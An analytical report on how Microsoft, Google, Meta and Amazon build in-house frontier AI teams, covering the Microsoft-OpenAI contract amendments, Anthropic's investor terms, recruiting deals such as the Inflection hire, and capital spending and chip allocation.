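Microsoft accepted OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 and afterwards held about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. According to OpenAI (2025), the agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It also extended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and, for the first time, included models made after AGI.

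An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Fortune (2025) called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early based on one impressive model. Still, only OpenAI could start the process, and the summary neither defines AGI nor names the panel's members.

OpenAI gained a lot too. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI could rent from any provider, though it committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI could also develop some products with third parties and release some open-weights models.

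The research licence was shorter than the licence to models. It would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. According to the summary, weights, architecture and code don't count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them until 2032. Models intended only for internal use or research do count, and a lab's strongest model may stay inside the lab for months. From 2031, Microsoft could be entitled to OpenAI's released models but not to the internal ones, or to the methods behind either.

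The most interesting term for an in-house unit is a new limit on models built with OpenAI's intellectual property. If Microsoft used that property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, the models would be subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI described these as significantly larger than "the size of systems used to train leading models today" but gave no number. This wording repeats an old confusion, since the "size" of a training system could mean the speed of a cluster or the total FLOP it performs. The published terms put no such limit on models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's property.

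Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to document where its data and methods came from, which is consistent with its insistence that its own models involve no distillation. Proving independence would still be difficult. Engineers who have spent years with OpenAI's code can't forget what they learned, and the summary doesn't specify who would judge whether they had used it.

Suleyman has described the agreement as the turning point for his team. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a June 2026 interview on The Verge's Decoder podcast, he said that Microsoft had decided early in 2025 to build frontier models and had negotiated with that goal in mind. He had been assembling the team and its computing clusters since October. He added that OpenAI's models were still "powering the majority of what we do".

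### The February 2026 statement

OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership in February 2026. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their own relationship had not changed. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from deals with other clouds, and the contractual definition of AGI stayed the same.

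According to the statement, Microsoft's cloud exclusivity covered "stateless" APIs. An API lets a customer's software use a model, and a stateless one keeps no data from one request to the next. Amazon was preparing to offer a stateful service, which keeps an agent's data between steps. Agents generally need this, so the exclusivity covered the older kind of product but left OpenAI free to sell part of the newer kind elsewhere. This gave OpenAI an incentive to design products that fell outside the definition of stateless. Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

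### The April 2026 amendment

Two months later the companies dropped the distinction. Under the amendment, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced in the same words, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft doesn't support what the products need.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
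| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| Microsoft's licence to research methods | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds on AGI work that uses OpenAI's property | Apply until someone declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft mainly gave up exclusivity in exchange for money. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its sales at the old rate, which CNBC put at 20%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The Information reported that these payments are capped at $38 billion. At 20%,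 OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. Microsoft would then profit from OpenAI's sales only as a shareholder and as a supplier of computing power.

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so OpenAI no longer saves money by declaring AGI. This removes the worst incentive in the earlier versions of the contract. Both companies can also plan around a fixed date, which is useful to OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

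David Berry, an analyst Foley quotes, pointed out that Microsoft can now choose the best models from several developers, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud companies. The amendment did little harm to Microsoft's in-house unit. Exclusivity had helped Azure win customers, but the unit's researchers can learn just as much from model weights that a competitor also has. Once Amazon can sell the same OpenAI models, Microsoft also has more reason to want a good model that only it sells.

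### Whether the compute thresholds survived

The April amendment ended the AGI clause as it applied to payments, and exclusivity until AGI no longer has any meaning because there is no exclusivity left to end. Willison and Foley both conclude that the amendment ended the clause, but the announcement's wording about technology progress applies only to OpenAI's payments. The announcement doesn't mention the expert panel, the research licence or the compute thresholds, so it is unclear from the public text whether the thresholds are still in force.

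The limits that end with a declaration of AGI may well still apply. The companies called this agreement an amended one rather than a new one, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change. But they also said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and such limits make little sense if they have abolished the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI's June 2026 application to sell shares to the public didn't settle the question, because the company filed it confidentially, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

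If the October terms survive, a verified declaration of AGI would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods but also free Microsoft's own models from the thresholds. Whether Microsoft should want a declaration would depend on how much it still needed those methods.

The thresholds probably didn't constrain Microsoft's first frontier models, given how high OpenAI said they were, but they could matter later. If the thresholds were ten times the largest training runs of October 2025, and the largest runs triple every year, those runs would exceed them around the end of 2027, about when Suleyman's team is due to have its own frontier models.

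### What Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, on quite different terms from Microsoft's. By the end of June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion, with $8 billion in notes that convert into shares and $10 billion in non-voting stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Another $15 billion was available under a financing agreement. The contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12%, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

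Based on figures in Nolan (2026), Google's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $135 billion in June, or about 14% of the company at its valuation then. In April, Google had committed up to $40 billion more, $30 billion of which depends on milestones. It may also buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at Anthropic's IPO price.

These stakes carry very little power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares, shows that the non-voting class of shares belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board.

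In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and to run its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for a decade. Amazon doesn't get exclusivity, since Anthropic also sells its Claude models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

None of these terms gives Amazon or Google anything like Microsoft's right to OpenAI's weights and methods, and none restricts what they may build. Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, so other rights could exist. Under the visible terms, Amazon and Google have had less opportunity than Microsoft to learn from their partner, but no restrictions to negotiate away. Google hardly needed the help, but Amazon, whose own models have lagged, might have gained a lot from a licence like Microsoft's.

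### Reading another company's deal

Anyone judging a similar partnership should first look at the limits on competing work, because they can rule out an in-house programme whatever its budget. A fixed cap in FLOP becomes more restrictive every year as frontier models use more compute. A cap that applies only when a company uses its partner's technology is less restrictive, provided the contract defines what counts as use and who may inspect the evidence.

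Research rights are separate from the right to use a model, although press reports often describe both as "access to the technology". A company may have a licence to run a lab's model for ten years but no right to learn how the lab made it. If the licence excludes models that the lab keeps for itself, and the company's engineers cannot work alongside the lab's, an in-house unit will have to rediscover most of the methods on its own.

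Microsoft's licence expires in 2032, which leaves enough time to build a replacement if Suleyman keeps to his schedule. It is unclear from the published summaries whether Microsoft may keep running OpenAI's weights after that, or keep using its own models derived from them. If it can't, it would have to replace all of these models by the day the licence expires.

Exclusivity is usually the contract term that matters least to an in-house unit, though it gets the most press attention. It mainly protects a cloud business from rivals that want to sell the same model.

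If a right depends on a milestone, a reader should find out who can declare that the milestone has been reached, who can object, and what each of them would gain. Google's remaining $30 billion for Anthropic can depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. The targets are secret, but an accountant can check whether Anthropic has met them. Microsoft and OpenAI tied some of their most valuable rights to AGI. They tried three ways of deciding when it had arrived, then replaced the AGI condition with a date, at least for the payments.

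## Recruiting and organising the team

A company with the money and the legal right to build a frontier model still needs people who have trained one before. There aren't many of them, much of what they know is never written down, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A group that already works well together is therefore worth more than the same number of strangers.

Google merged two groups it already owned. Microsoft hired most of a start-up's staff. Meta bought nearly half of a company to get its chief executive, then recruited researchers one by one with very large pay offers.

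### Google merges Brain and DeepMind

Google Brain began inside Google in 2011, and its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014, and DeepMind later sought more independence. Until 2023 the two groups ran separate projects, even when these were very similar. For example, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, and Google's other researchers announced PaLM, which had 540 billion, in April 2022.

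About a week before Google released PaLM, DeepMind published evidence that models like it were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, and PaLM had about 1.4. Outsiders can't know whether a single team would have avoided the mistake, but it could at least have debated the balance between model size and data before training PaLM.

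The duplication became harder to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 Pichai combined the groups as Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became Google's chief scientist and helped lead the first big joint project, the Gemini family of models. Gemini 1.0 came out that December, less than eight months after the merger.

This kind of merger needs no licence fee or regulator's approval, and the staff already know the company's chips and software. But some managers lose their jobs or their independence, and the company gives up the chance to back two approaches to the same problem. Most platform companies can't do this because they don't own two strong groups.

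### Microsoft hires Inflection's staff

Inflection was a two-year-old start-up with its own models and a friendly chatbot called Pi, which had few users. In March 2024, Nadella told Microsoft employees that Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, would form a new organisation called Microsoft AI (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Almost everyone else at Inflection moved too.

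Microsoft hired staff from Inflection through a set of separate agreements, instead of buying the company with its products, contracts and debts as in an ordinary acquisition. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later reviewed the agreements. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft made job offers to individual employees and paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring, and agreed to lend some of the departing engineers back temporarily to help Inflection's new staff.

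The licence cost $620 million and the promise not to sue $30 million, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, much as it would have after a sale, but it still existed, owned Pi and could license its technology to others.

Lawyers call this a *reverse acquihire*, a term that NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, also applies to Meta's deal with Scale AI. In 2026, American companies have to notify the government of mergers worth more than $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Microsoft paid Inflection almost five times that. But the rules cover purchases of shares and assets. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as a purchase, because the seller can go on using and selling the technology, and neither does hiring,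 because a company doesn't own its employees. Companies therefore often conclude that they needn't notify anyone, and regulators may hear of a deal only after it has closed, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. The buyer also avoids a waiting period during which other labs could approach the same researchers.

The test under British law is whether the buyer has taken control of an "enterprise", meaning some or all of a business's activities. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. They had resigned individually, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that they could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.

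The CMA disagreed. It concluded that Microsoft had obtained more than it could have bought piece by piece on the open market, because the team had shared methods and established projects and could start work on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough to make this a merger even without the licence.

It then cleared the deal in September 2024, because Pi was too small to put much pressure on its competitors. A company that makes a similar deal with a stronger start-up can't count on clearance.

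American regulators have since become more interested in these deals. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said it was starting to examine whether they were attempts to get around merger review. No regulator had yet unwound one, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* that the FTC's top antitrust official went further in March, saying the deals appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules. In June Ferguson told MLex that the agency had become better at spotting the deals before they closed but was still studying whether its powers were adequate.

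Amazon's experience shows that hiring a team is only the first step. In June 2024 it hired the founders of Adept AI and about two-thirds of the startup's staff. It later put one of the founders, David Luan, in charge of its AGI Lab, which it closed in 2026.

### Llama 4 and the Scale AI deal

Meta's first Llama model came from FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research group, in early 2023. Most of the researchers who wrote the paper on it had left within about two years, some of them to found the French lab Mistral. A more product-minded group at Meta took over the later versions.

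In April 2025 that group released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, which Meta then postponed. An experimental version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, immediately took second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The version that people could download ranked below months-old models from rivals when the site tested it.

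Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained the model on the test questions. Meta denied this, and its use of special versions on LMArena doesn't prove it. Senior managers also use benchmark scores to judge whether their own team is succeeding, so a version built to score well can mislead them as easily as it misleads customers.

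Zuckerberg decided to rebuild the organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. The shares carry no voting rights, so Meta could say that it hadn't bought control. But in February 2026 three senators cited the deal in a letter urging regulators not to let such arrangements escape the usual merger reviews, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

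Meta's $14.3 billion bought nearly half of Scale, which the deal valued at about $29 billion. People often describe the whole sum as the price of hiring Wang, which overstates it. The stake was an awkward asset because Scale sold data to Meta's competitors, and OpenAI began winding down its work with Scale within days. Wang had never led the training of a frontier model, but he was a manager who knew the industry and could recruit. Meta also got some of Scale's best people.

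### What the offers were worth

Meta recruited quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on one Friday in June 2025. By the end of that month, it had taken at least 14 researchers from other labs, mostly OpenAI, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a progress report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026).

Kahn puts the reported packages as high as hundreds of millions of dollars including shares, and Kan and colleagues say that some offers exceeded $1 billion. These figures are for offers, and Meta hasn't published the contracts that people signed. The few public disputes about pay are also a reason for caution. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month, replied that he and his colleagues hadn't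 received such bonuses. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package from Meta that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch joined Meta a couple of months later, on terms that neither side has disclosed.

Even an accurate total is a poor guide to what a researcher will receive. Employers usually hand over shares in instalments, so a $300 million package spread evenly over six years pays $50 million to somebody who leaves after one. The package's value also changes with the share price, and the largest totals may assume bonuses that few people earn. Employees negotiating a raise and rivals trying to keep their staff both have reason to quote the highest number they have heard.

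Very large offers can cause trouble inside the company as well. A researcher who has stayed for eight years may learn that a newcomer doing similar work has been offered many times their pay. Meta then has to pay the veterans more, lose some of them, or persuade them that the newcomers know something they don't.

### Close to the products or apart from them

After hiring researchers, a company has to decide how closely they should work with its product teams. Product teams always have urgent problems, and researchers who spend their time fixing them aren't running the experiments that will improve next year's model. Researchers who work entirely apart from product teams may pursue benchmark scores that don't matter to customers. The product team may then prefer an outside supplier's model to the company's own, particularly at Microsoft, where OpenAI's models are already available.

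Suleyman at first ran both products and research at Microsoft. In 2024 Nadella put him in charge of the consumer Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, as well as the new research group. This arrangement suited Microsoft while its contract still barred it from pursuing AGI. Suleyman kept running Copilot when he founded the superintelligence team in November 2025.

The arrangement ended on 17 March 2026, when Nadella combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, and left Suleyman to concentrate on models (Nadella and Suleyman, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*). Suleyman promised world-class models "over the next 5 years". Both men presented the change as long planned. That may be true, but Suleyman had just lost the company's main AI product and would probably have said the same if it were not. According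 to Constantin's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (2026), Andreou was overseeing 11,000 people by June.

To keep models and products connected, Suleyman and Andreou sit on a joint Copilot leadership team with the heads of the Office apps and the underlying platform. Each side can raise complaints there, but the arrangement doesn't oblige Copilot to use Microsoft's models. The product side has also kept changing. In October, *The head of Office and Teams work is leaving Microsoft* (Hale, 2026) reported another senior departure there. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026).

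Google moved in the opposite direction, putting the Gemini app's team inside Google DeepMind in October 2024. Meta tried to combine the two approaches. Wang's main models come from a small group called TBD Lab. In March 2026, Meta also created an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, rather than Wang. Kahn notes that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets.

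By the summer Meta was making heavy use of the new organisation. According to Kan and colleagues, about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of the company's recent graduates, were to spend their working time writing tasks for models to practise on during post-training. They consider this one of Meta's biggest advantages, because good tasks are scarce and specialist firms charge a lot for them. By comparison, the data company Mercor logged expert hours in the second quarter equal to about 4,800 full-time workers. This is a good use of a large company's staff if the engineers are willing, but many of them presumably joined Meta to build something else, and engineers who are bored can write a lot of useless tasks.

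FAIR fared worse in the reorganisation. Meta had founded it in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to do long-term research and publish it. In August 2025 FAIR became one of four parts of the superintelligence organisation, and that October Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI groups, including FAIR, while sparing TBD Lab. LeCun, who doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, left around the end of the year to start his own company. Meta may have been right to concentrate its resources after Llama 4, but if LeCun is right about language models, it has lost the people most likely to recognise their limits.

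### What the Allen Institute lost

A week after the Copilot change, Microsoft began hiring from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft's late co-founder Paul Allen. Microsoft hired Farhadi, who had just stepped down as Ai2's chief executive, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and the research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. GeekWire found that by May at least ten people had moved from Ai2 to Suleyman's team, including the core of the group behind OLMo, Ai2's main language model.

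Ai2 publishes the training data, code and evaluation tools behind its models as well as the weights, so outside researchers can check how a result came about or repeat the work. Few other organisations do this. Microsoft hasn't released its frontier models, and although Farhadi remains "a big advocate of open source", GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) found no prospect of an open release in the near term. If the former OLMo team now discovers a cheaper way to train a model, Microsoft can keep the method to itself.

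However, the team Microsoft recruited from Ai2 was already in an insecure position. Ai2's main funder, a foundation with $3.1 billion, was switching from funding an overall annual budget to funding individual proposals, and was expected to favour applications over new base models, according to people who spoke to GeekWire. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said openly that work at the largest scale was "really hard" inside a non-profit. Some of these researchers might well have left for another company if Microsoft had not hired them. Ai2 still has a $152 million project to build open models for science, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia, and a new computing cluster for the work.

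Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington. The university can still list them as faculty, and its students may benefit from the connection, but it has to share the three researchers' time with one of the most demanding employers in the field. Their best recent knowledge may also be confidential, which would make it harder for them to supervise students well.

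### Departures and other signs

Senior researchers leaving soon after they arrive is a warning sign, but turnover is high across the industry. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and joined Meta in August, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Andrew Tulloch's departure from Meta became public about two weeks later. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant. His reasons for leaving are unclear, but the timing suggests it wasn't because a project had failed.

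In July Kan and colleagues had listed Tulloch among Meta's notable hires and warned that letting top researchers walk away could be close to "a death sentence" for the unit. One departure doesn't amount to that. Meta released stronger models the month after he left, though their training must already have been well advanced. A better measure is how many of the senior people who joined in a given quarter are still there after one year and after two. Headcount can hide losses. A unit that hires 40 people, loses 15 and replaces them with 20 others has grown, but it has lost more than a third of its original hires.

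The reasons people leave also matter. Meta recruited three people from OpenAI's computing team in April 2026, and one had quit by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure group. At the end of June it hired the founders of Virtue AI, a safety start-up, including the Berkeley professor Dawn Song. About three months later it dismissed the people it had hired from the start-up. A spokesman said the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). According to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), he blamed a clash of working styles and said that safety work would continue. Either Meta misjudged the team when it hired them, or it couldn't work with specialists whose job includes raising objections, which would be much more serious.

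Frequent restructuring is easier to see from outside. Between June 2025 and May 2026 Meta created its superintelligence organisation, divided it into four, cut 600 jobs, added Saba's group and then moved thousands of engineers into it. One large reorganisation after a failure like Llama 4 is reasonable. But when another follows before the first has produced a model, nobody can tell whether the earlier plan was bad, and researchers lose weeks finding out who they report to.

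The time to a first model gives a rough check on all this.

| Team | Formed | First general model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2023 | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Under 8 months |
| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | 17 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | About 9 months |

Google started with two experienced groups, and Microsoft was working under OpenAI's cap on model size, so the gap between them is weak evidence of either team's skill. Nine months looks fast for Meta, which was rebuilding its training software at the same time, but Muse Spark was a small model that trailed the leaders in several areas. A new team can produce a first model quickly by setting a modest goal. Its second and third models are a harder test of the team because they have to be larger and need far more computing power.

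## Getting computing power and deciding who inside the company may use it

Amazon spends more on data centres and equipment than Microsoft, Google or Meta, yet its own models have lagged behind the best ones. Most of its computing power serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Amazon's. An in-house unit therefore depends less on the company's total spending than on how many chips senior managers let it use.

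### What the four companies spend

The table shows capital expenditure in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual figures are sums of quarters, chosen to match the other companies' calendar years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 131 | 78.7 | About 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 52.5 | 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
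| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 45.2 | About 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 34.9 | 135–145 |

The four together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Alphabet spent almost as much in those three months as in all of 2024, when it spent $52.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai*. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars that year.

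The companies don't report AI spending separately. Google comes closest, saying that the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went into technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65% of that infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Microsoft spent roughly three-quarters of its total on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. A year earlier the share was about half, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). But some of these processors are ordinary ones that have little to do with AI. Amazon's total of $78.7 billion also covers warehouses and delivery, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of it.

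A company can lower its spending forecast without changing its plans. In April 2026 Microsoft expected about $190 billion of capital expenditure in the calendar year. In July it lowered the figure to $175 billion but cancelled nothing. It had raised its estimate of how long its data centres would last from 15 years to 25. A lease that covers most of a building's life is treated as a purchase on credit and included in capital expenditure, while a lease that covers less is treated as rent and left out. Microsoft (2026) explained that the longer estimate would cause more of its future leases to count as rent. In October it cut the forecast again, to $170 billion, this time because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

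Higher spending doesn't always buy more computing power either. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its April forecast to dearer components.

### Four large sites

Companies usually measure their biggest data centers in gigawatts, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The announced figure is generally the planned capacity of the finished site, and the first building may open years before the last.

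Amazon opened Project Rainier in Indiana in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, and it plans more than two gigawatts of capacity there. The site is Amazon's best known for AI, but Amazon built it for another company, Anthropic, which trains and runs its models there.

Microsoft calls its largest AI sites Fairwater. One near Atlanta began operating in October 2025. That month, Nadella said another in Wisconsin would grow to two gigawatts. Both use Nvidia accelerators, and a dedicated network connects them so they can share a training run. When an analyst asked about the two sites in January 2026, Hood called them "multiyear deliveries" and advised investors not to focus on particular locations.

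Meta planned Prometheus, in Ohio, as its first one-gigawatt cluster and aimed to start it in 2026. To save time, it decided to spread the chips across its own data centres, nearby rented buildings and weatherproof tents. Its later projects in Texas and Louisiana will take longer. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will start leasing the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.

In October 2025, Google announced a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam, India, on which it plans to spend $15 billion over five years. Google depends less than its rivals on any single giant site, since it trained the largest of its first Gemini models on TPUs in several data centres at once.

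The prices in these announcements are hard to compare because some include the chips and others cover little more than buildings and power equipment. Google's $15 billion, for example, wouldn't pay for a gigawatt of Nvidia's current accelerators.

### What a gigawatt site costs

Nvidia sells its GB200 accelerators in racks of 72. A rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator, including the ordinary processors and network switches inside it. Suppose that cooling, power losses and the wider network add a fifth, which brings the total to 2 kilowatts. A gigawatt then supports

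1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 500,000 accelerators.

At the speed assumed in the first section, that many chips could do the arithmetic for a training run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight hours. In practice nobody could coordinate them that well, but a site of this size has the capacity for much more than one such run.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At the $55 billion midpoint, Nvidia's share is 64%, close to the share of Google's infrastructure spending that goes to servers and networking. As a rough check, Microsoft added about a gigawatt between April and June 2026, and its capital expenditure that quarter was $41 billion. The comparison is loose because some of that money paid for replacements and for sites that will open later.

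Google and Microsoft both spread the cost of servers over six years. The table below compares that with spreading it over three. It spreads the other $20 billion over 20 years, midway between Microsoft's old and new estimates of its buildings' useful life, and assumes electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industrial customers pay. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.

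| Yearly cost | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment ($35 billion) | $5.8 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Buildings and everything else ($20 billion) | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $7.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Cost per accelerator per hour, if none is ever idle | $1.72 | $3.05 |

Staff, repairs and interest cost extra. If the company borrowed the whole $55 billion at 5%, interest would add $2.75 billion in the first year.

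Halving the life of the chips raises the yearly cost by 78%, while doubling the price of electricity raises it by only 9%. A company in a hurry can therefore afford to pay well over the usual rate for power that is available sooner.

An accelerator that still works after three years can be worth replacing if the site's power supply is fixed, because a newer one might do several times as much work with the same 2 kilowatts. When chips are scarce, old accelerators are worth keeping because customers will pay for them too. The better choice depends on whether power or chips are scarcer, and that can change within the six years.

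In January 2026 an analyst pointed out to Microsoft that it spreads the cost of servers over six years, while its customers' commitments averaged only two and a half. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that the average included many short contracts for office software. She said customers had already signed contracts covering most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying. These contracts protect Microsoft as long as the customers can pay. An in-house unit signs no such contract, so if its chips become obsolete early, its parent company bears the whole loss.

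### Dividing the chips

A platform company can use the same accelerator to serve a cloud customer, run a partner's model, serve users of its own products, or train its next model. Suppose its in-house unit wants 100,000 accelerators for 90 days. At $1.72 an hour for each chip, the company would record a cost of about $370 million. But if cloud customers would have paid $4 an hour per chip, the company gives up about $860 million in sales. While chips are scarce, those lost sales are the real cost of the training run, and the finance chief has good reason to object to it.

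On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, Hood described how the company allocates its computing power. It first meets the growing demand for its own Copilot products for office work and programming, then supplies research and development, including chips for the AI researchers it has been hiring. Azure, the cloud business, gets the remainder. Azure's revenue had grown 39% that quarter, and Hood said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the two quarters before the call.

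Microsoft may have given up fairly little revenue. Azure's revenue rose 41% to more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026, so it averaged about $18 billion a quarter the year before. One percentage point of growth was therefore worth about $180 million a quarter. Hood's remark implies that Microsoft gave up at least that much, though "over 40" sets no upper limit. Her figure also covers both Copilot and research, so it doesn't show how much revenue the cloud business lost because of Suleyman's team.

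Nadella had defended the principle the previous October, saying that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run. He was also willing to turn down cloud business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. In April 2026, Hood expected the tension between Microsoft's own products and Azure to persist and capacity to stay short through at least the end of the year.

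By October, Microsoft had allocated extra computing capacity to customers of Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and Azure's growth had reached 48%, according to AlphaSense's summary of the October earnings call. According to the same summary, Microsoft wants its MAI models to come close to each leading model within three to six months of its release, and to cost far less to train. This takes fewer chips than trying to beat the leading models, which makes it easier for Microsoft to supply both its researchers and its customers.

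In July 2026 Pichai told analysts that Google gives computing power first to frontier models aimed at AGI, because they are "the foundation for everything we do", according to Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026*. Search, YouTube and other core products come next, followed by cloud customers. These stated priorities give Google DeepMind a stronger claim to its parent's chips than Microsoft's researchers have to Microsoft's.

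But a unit's high priority doesn't show how many chips it gets. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in the third quarter, partly because it sold TPU systems outright, so it had plenty of computing power left for customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google was also renting capacity from other companies while it built its own, which its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, called a "bridging strategy." Rented capacity costs more, and Google warned that renting would reduce its profit margins, according to S&P Global (2026). So Google was paying extra to avoid a harder choice between its researchers and its customers.

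Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked mainly about customers in October. He said that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that most of this year's capital expenditure was for AWS. Amazon's decision in July to shelve most Nova models and move their computing power to Abbeel's group suggests that its in-house teams didn't have enough for several model programmes at once.

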